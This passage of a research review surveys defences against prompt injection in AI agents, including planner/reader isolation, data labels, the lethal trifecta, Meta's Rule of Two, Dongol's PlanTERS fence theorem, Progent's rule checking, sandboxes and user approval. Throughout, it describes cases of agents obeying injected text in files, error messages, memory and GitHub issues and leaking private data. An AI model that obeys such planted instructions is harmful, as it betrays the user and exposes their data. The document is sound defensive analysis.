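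The planner can handle some of these by preparing a branch for each possibility, as with the meeting request. This doesn't work when the text could contain almost any instruction. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran this task on CaMeL with the policies off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker could then choose the actions, as with an ordinary agent. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked the attacks, but such policies also stop the agent from following the instructions in a genuine file.

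Both attacks that succeeded against Randori also involved a file. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Because the user had authorised a payment on the file's instructions, the planner had endorsed its contents. Without that endorsement, the labels would have blocked the genuine payment as well as the false one. Blocking only the false one requires judging whether the request is genuine, which a label can't do. Garby and colleagues note that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's evaluation was the same case, which CaMeL's designers consider outside the threats it addresses.

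The user can make that judgement instead. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. In Prudentia, the user can endorse the whole email once and let the agent carry out all ten, whereas FIDES would require approval for each. This saves nine interruptions, but if an attacker has slipped in an eleventh item and the user doesn't notice, the agent will treat that item as trusted too.

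Coding agents often need to read an error message to decide what to do next. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker put a command in such a message and disguised it as a repair step. An isolated planner would have read neither the command nor the details of the error. FIDES would let the planner read the message, but would then block consequential actions such as installing a package, which the repair may require.

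## Can taking away an agent's powers make a successful injection harmless?

FIDES blocks payments and other consequential actions once its planner has read untrusted text, whether or not that text contains an attack. Restricting actions can also protect an agent that has no separate planner and reader. Its developers assume that an attacker will sometimes take over the model, so they limit what a compromised model can do. If the email assistant can't send anything, the tax records stay in the mailbox even if the assistant obeys the stranger's paragraph.

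*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. For example, after a researcher showed that an image's web address could carry data out of a Microsoft product, the company deterministically blocked that route and similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. But such a block covers only the routes its designers thought of. The EchoLeak attack, for example, got past a restriction on images by going through an approved Microsoft service.

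### The lethal trifecta

A simple rule for deciding which power to remove comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data

The email assistant has all three. The mailbox contains the tax records, anyone who knows its address can add text to it, and the assistant can send mail. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but some ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. An assistant without a sending tool can still leak data if it can load an image, visit a web page or show the user a link to click.

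Companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. Willison warns that they can't do this for users who connect tools from different makers, because each tool may be harmless until the user adds another. A single tool can also create the risk. One MCP server for GitHub could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found.

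The trifecta covers only theft. An injection that deletes files or pays a false invoice doesn't need to send any data to the attacker.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to these other harms. It recommends that an agent do no more than two of the following in one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions.

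Meta's own example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to collect and forward the inbox's private contents. The table applies Meta's three remedies to the stranger's request for tax records.

| What the assistant gives up | How it works | Effect on the stranger's request |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | It never reads the request |
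| Private data | It runs without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | It may obey, but has no tax records to send |
| Unsupervised communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | It may write the message, but can't send it alone |

The last remedy is the most practical for a real inbox. An assistant can't summarise most people's mail if it ignores messages from strangers, or any mail if it has no access to the inbox. Trusting certain senders also fails if an attacker breaks into one of their accounts.

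An agent's powers can change during a session. In one of Meta's examples, an agent starts on the open web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. It may still be carrying an instruction from a web page, but it can't send out what it finds. The instruction could still do damage if the agent can change the internal systems.

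Meta acknowledges that an injection can still make an agent that follows the rule give a false answer, and that a user may approve a request without reading it. The rule also doesn't specify exactly when an agent must lose a power, or how to treat a task that requires giving a stranger some private information.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) addresses both questions with PlanTERS, a mathematical framework for agents that commit to a plan based on the user's request before they read anything untrusted. A *monitor*, which is ordinary software, allows or denies each tool call and each attempt to read untrusted content.

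The traditional standard for such systems is *noninterference*, which requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's secrets, whatever the attacker sends. This is too strict for a useful assistant. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If a stranger emails to ask for one, the assistant discloses private data, as Alice wants, but noninterference forbids this. Someone could list the permitted disclosures, but would need a new list for every task.

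Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary *reference agent*, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content. An attacker can *distinguish* two possible secrets if the same email would get them a different response depending on which secret is the real one. The agent is *relatively secure* if

every pair of secrets the attacker can distinguish with the real agent is also a pair they can distinguish with the reference agent.

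The attacker may send the reference agent a different email to do this. Two of Dongol's examples show why that matters:

- A stranger doesn't ask for a meeting but includes an instruction to send the calendar, and Alice's assistant obeys. This is acceptable under the definition, because a genuine request would have got the same calendar from the reference agent.
- The assistant also has access to a private reset code, and the injection tells it to include the code in its reply. This is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

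The definition therefore measures what the injection adds to the attacker's knowledge, not whether the assistant obeyed it. In the calendar example, the assistant did something Alice had not authorised.

The test also doesn't measure how much the attacker learns at once. Suppose an assistant is meant to tell callers whether their guess at a four-digit code is right. A single wrong guess normally rules out only one of 10,000 codes. An injection that reveals the whole code still passes the test, because an attacker could already distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them. The injection fails a stricter version that Dongol also defines, in which the attacker must choose what to send the reference agent without knowing the secret.

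### Where the fence goes

A *fence* is a rule that withdraws an agent's tools once it reads untrusted content. In Dongol's simplest example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. An injection in the email makes the agent fetch an address that contains the account number. If the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, the model can still request the page, but the monitor blocks the request. The agent is also safe if it has only the inbox or only the fetching tool, which is consistent with the trifecta.

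The timing is crucial. Dongol considers plans in which the agent reads an email and a secret, and gives up its sending tool at some point:

- If it gives up the tool after reading both, an injection can send the secret first.
- If it gives up the tool after the email but before the secret, an injection can send anything that was already in the agent's memory.
- If it gives up the tool before the email, no injection that consists of a single tool call can cause a leak.

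The restriction also has to stay in place after the agent reads untrusted content. Suppose an agent handles several emails in turn and gets its sending tool back after each one. The first email may still be in the model's input, so an instruction in it can take effect once the tool is back. The agent can safely regain its tools only in a fresh session that contains nothing untrusted.

A fresh session is hard to guarantee if the agent has a long-term memory. In a real attack called SpAIware, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. ChatGPT then followed the instruction in later conversations and leaked the user's messages through image addresses. In Dongol's model of this attack, the fence fails if the monitor treats the memory as part of the fresh session, but works if the monitor counts loading the memory as reading untrusted content.

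### The fence theorem

Suppose the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. Dongol proves that the agent is then relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever text its model mistakes for an instruction. The proof assumes that:

- each injection the model obeys produces a single tool call
- when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses
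- the run ends, or, if it could continue forever, the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever
- the attacker sees the content and order of the messages that reach them, but not their timing or any refused calls
- trusted software carries out the plan, and every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When an injection makes the real agent attempt a call, the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference agent can wait. Every other step is the same for both, so the attacker receives the same messages from each. Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verified the result.

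This argument does not depend on recognising an attack. As long as its assumptions hold, better wording would not help the improved attacker that beat Claude Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

Restricting an agent's powers doesn't always make an injection harmless. If one injection can set off several steps, it may leak a secret without calling a tool. In one example, the agent's plan is to read a secret and an email, then send the email back to its author. The injection replaces the stored email with the secret, so the planned message delivers the secret instead. The restrictions can't block that message because the task requires it. One remedy is to run the injected steps in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that discards their changes. The restrictions must then also stop those steps from reading more untrusted content, because an attacker who runs a website can learn something just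 from which page the agent requests.

Visible refusals can also reveal a secret. Suppose a monitor lets the agent fetch only a newsletter, and an injection tells the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret number is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor allows the first request and blocks the second, so an attacker who can tell whether a request went out learns whether the number is 0.

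### What PlanTERS does not cover

PlanTERS concerns leaks, so it does not cover an injection that makes an agent delete files or pay the wrong person without revealing anything. It also does not cover multi-agent systems, side channels, planners that make mistakes, or tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

Dongol also lists poisoned tools as outside the framework, but models simplified versions of two attacks that Invariant Labs demonstrated. In these models, hostile tool descriptions are untrusted text that the agent reads before anything else. Both attacks fail if a fence then withdraws every tool except the one for writing to Alice's chosen recipient. Withdrawing only the tools of the server that supplied the descriptions isn't enough, because a hostile description can still make the agent misuse another server's email tool.

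The most important exclusion is agents whose model chooses every call. The email assistant is one, because it decides each step after reading the result of the last. It has no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Withdrawing tools also stops the agent from using them for the user's own task. Asking the user for approval lets the agent use a tool after reading untrusted content, but how well this works depends heavily on what the user approves.

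Suppose Alice approves a reply to each email, and each approval lets the agent send one message, whatever it contains. An injection can make the agent send private data before it sends the planned reply. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted.

If Alice approves the exact message, the monitor blocks any other message, so an injection can at most send her approved reply early. Dongol proves that this arrangement is relatively secure against any injection that tries to send a message, provided that the model doesn't keep following the injected instructions forever and the attacker can't observe timing. An attacker who can observe timing may learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply, because the reply goes out early only if they match, but this reveals far less than the private data itself.

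If the agent may send only one message per task, an injection can still use that message before the plan does. The limit works when the plan sends its message before the agent reads anything untrusted, because none is left for the injection.

### Verdicts on the dual-LLM design

PlanTERS also covers designs with a planner and a quarantined reader. In one example, the plan asks the reader to write a reply using Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, then sends the reply to the stranger. An injection in the email makes the reader quote the notes. The reader has no tools, but the plan sends whatever it writes, so this design leaks private data unless the data is labeled.

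With labels like CaMeL's, any reply counts as private because the reader had the notes when writing it. The monitor therefore refuses to send the reply, which is secure however the reader behaves, unless the attacker can see the contents of refused messages. But the monitor also refuses honest replies, so the stranger never receives anything. A monitor that refuses every call would also pass Dongol's test, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

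Labels on data can miss information that a choice reveals. Suppose the plan asks the reader a question, then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither number is private, so both pass the check. But an injection can make the reader's answer depend on the notes, and the stranger then learns something about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode that should prevent this by also labeling values according to the choices that led to them. Dongol did not model that mode.

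### Progent's rules for each tool

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works with agents that PlanTERS excludes, because it doesn't need a fixed plan. It puts a checking program between the agent and its tools. The program compares each tool call with a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. The program refuses any call that no rule allows.

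A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Since it may have read hostile text by then, another program checks each proposal. If A is the set of calls allowed now and A′ the set allowed after the change, the change takes effect automatically only if

A′ ⊆ A,

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval.

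Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The rule-writing model proposes adding the tools for this. The change would allow more calls, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing posts only to that name, and this takes effect at once.
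4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox. Even if this fools the model into proposing a rule that allows it, the change needs approval and the user can refuse.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without a loss in completed tasks. The first rules, without later changes, reduced it to 2.5%. In the main test, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every change. The 1.0% therefore doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance, but the test also didn't use Progent's main safeguard, the ability to refuse new permissions. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Of the proposed changes, 6% needed approval.

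Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. The researchers removed two AgentDojo attacks for this reason, which both steered the agent towards a particular hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the protection depends on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results could lead to looser rules. Progent also doesn't protect the text the agent writes, so a summary can still repeat a false bank account number.

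### An adaptive test of Progent

Progent's developers found that attacks designed to loosen its rules raised the success rate only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer. They used an adaptive attack meant to get the rule writer to permit the harmful action. The table shows the average attack success rates over three runs.

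| Simulated software | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. The researchers suspect that its milder wording also made it less persuasive to the agent, so the 2.6% may be due more to the attack's weakness than to Progent. They used one small model, one handmade attack template and eight user tasks for each kind of software. The office results can't show whether Progent helps, because no attack succeeded in those tests even without it.

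This is much weaker evidence than Nasr and colleagues' tests of filters and trained models, where attackers had many attempts to improve their texts. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack optimised by computer, or one that used only permitted calls, which is the obvious next test.

Under attack, the defence also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. On office tasks, where no attacks had succeeded without the defence, completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5%. In the developers' test, the defence reduced GPT-4o's completion rate little or not at all, so part of the drop may be due to a small model writing poor rules.

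### Sandboxes

Progent checks what an agent asks its tools to do, but a tool that runs commands can do almost anything. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever command it receives. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a hostile error message got coding agents to send out secret keys. If a sandbox had kept the agents from reading the keys or connecting to the attacker's server, they could have obeyed the message without leaking the keys.

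OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that the software running an agent doesn't automatically provide such isolation. It recommends identifying the worst outcome an agent can cause before a person or another system has to make a decision. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug in a private project can propose a change but can't add it to the finished program. If hostile text in the project tells the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, separate rules block both actions. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, so the project also needs a reviewer who won't approve such a change.

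Limiting an agent's powers takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who find this tiresome can turn off all permission requests instead, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

### Asking the user

Many products ask the user before an agent acts. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft considers this approval step a very effective protection where it can't block the harm another way.

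Requiring people to approve an agent's actions works only if they look at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with commands known to be dangerous gives clearer evidence. Anthropic found that human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), according to the blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called *approval fatigue*. A classifier that checked the same commands blocked 937 (89%) and did not get worse over time.

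Anthropic has since made automatic checking the default for several of its subscription plans. The figures support using it to replace routine requests, but the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The classifier is also another model that an attacker can try to fool, and the one in veganmosfet's trials often let untrusted code run.

People may make better decisions when they have fewer, more meaningful ones to make. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that they read the plans more carefully, though plans may also need correcting more often. Asking only about new permissions, as Progent does, would reduce the number of requests, and Dongol's results suggest that each request should show the exact message and recipient. The WhatsApp attack succeeded partly because the confirmation window hid the stolen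 chats.

Even a careful approval covers only one action. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message doesn't remove the agent's access to sensitive records or stop it from disclosing them some other way.

### When the agent must act after reading

A fence does not interfere with a task that ends with a summary. The email assistant can lose its sending tool before it opens the stranger's message and still tell the user what the message says. If the user also wants a reply, the assistant cannot send it. Dongol's definition does not count this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too.

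In a real attack through GitHub's MCP server, a user asked an agent to look at problem reports in a public project. One report contained instructions to gather private information and publish it in a pull request, and the agent did so. In Dongol's model, withdrawing the pull-request tool before the agent obeys the report stops the leak. But the user may have wanted the agent to fix the reported problems, and it would need the same tool to submit the fixes.

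The email assistant could reply from a separate session that has the stranger's message but no access to the tax records. It could still accept the meeting on Thursday, but an injection could not make it send the records. Letting it reply only to the original sender would be a much weaker protection, because the sender is the attacker.

A separate session without the tax records doesn't help if the sender really is the user's accountant, because the task is then to send those records. Someone has to decide whether the request is genuine. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem for such defences, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure. The usual solution is to ask the user, but a user who has already approved 50 harmless requests that day may approve a harmful one without checking it.
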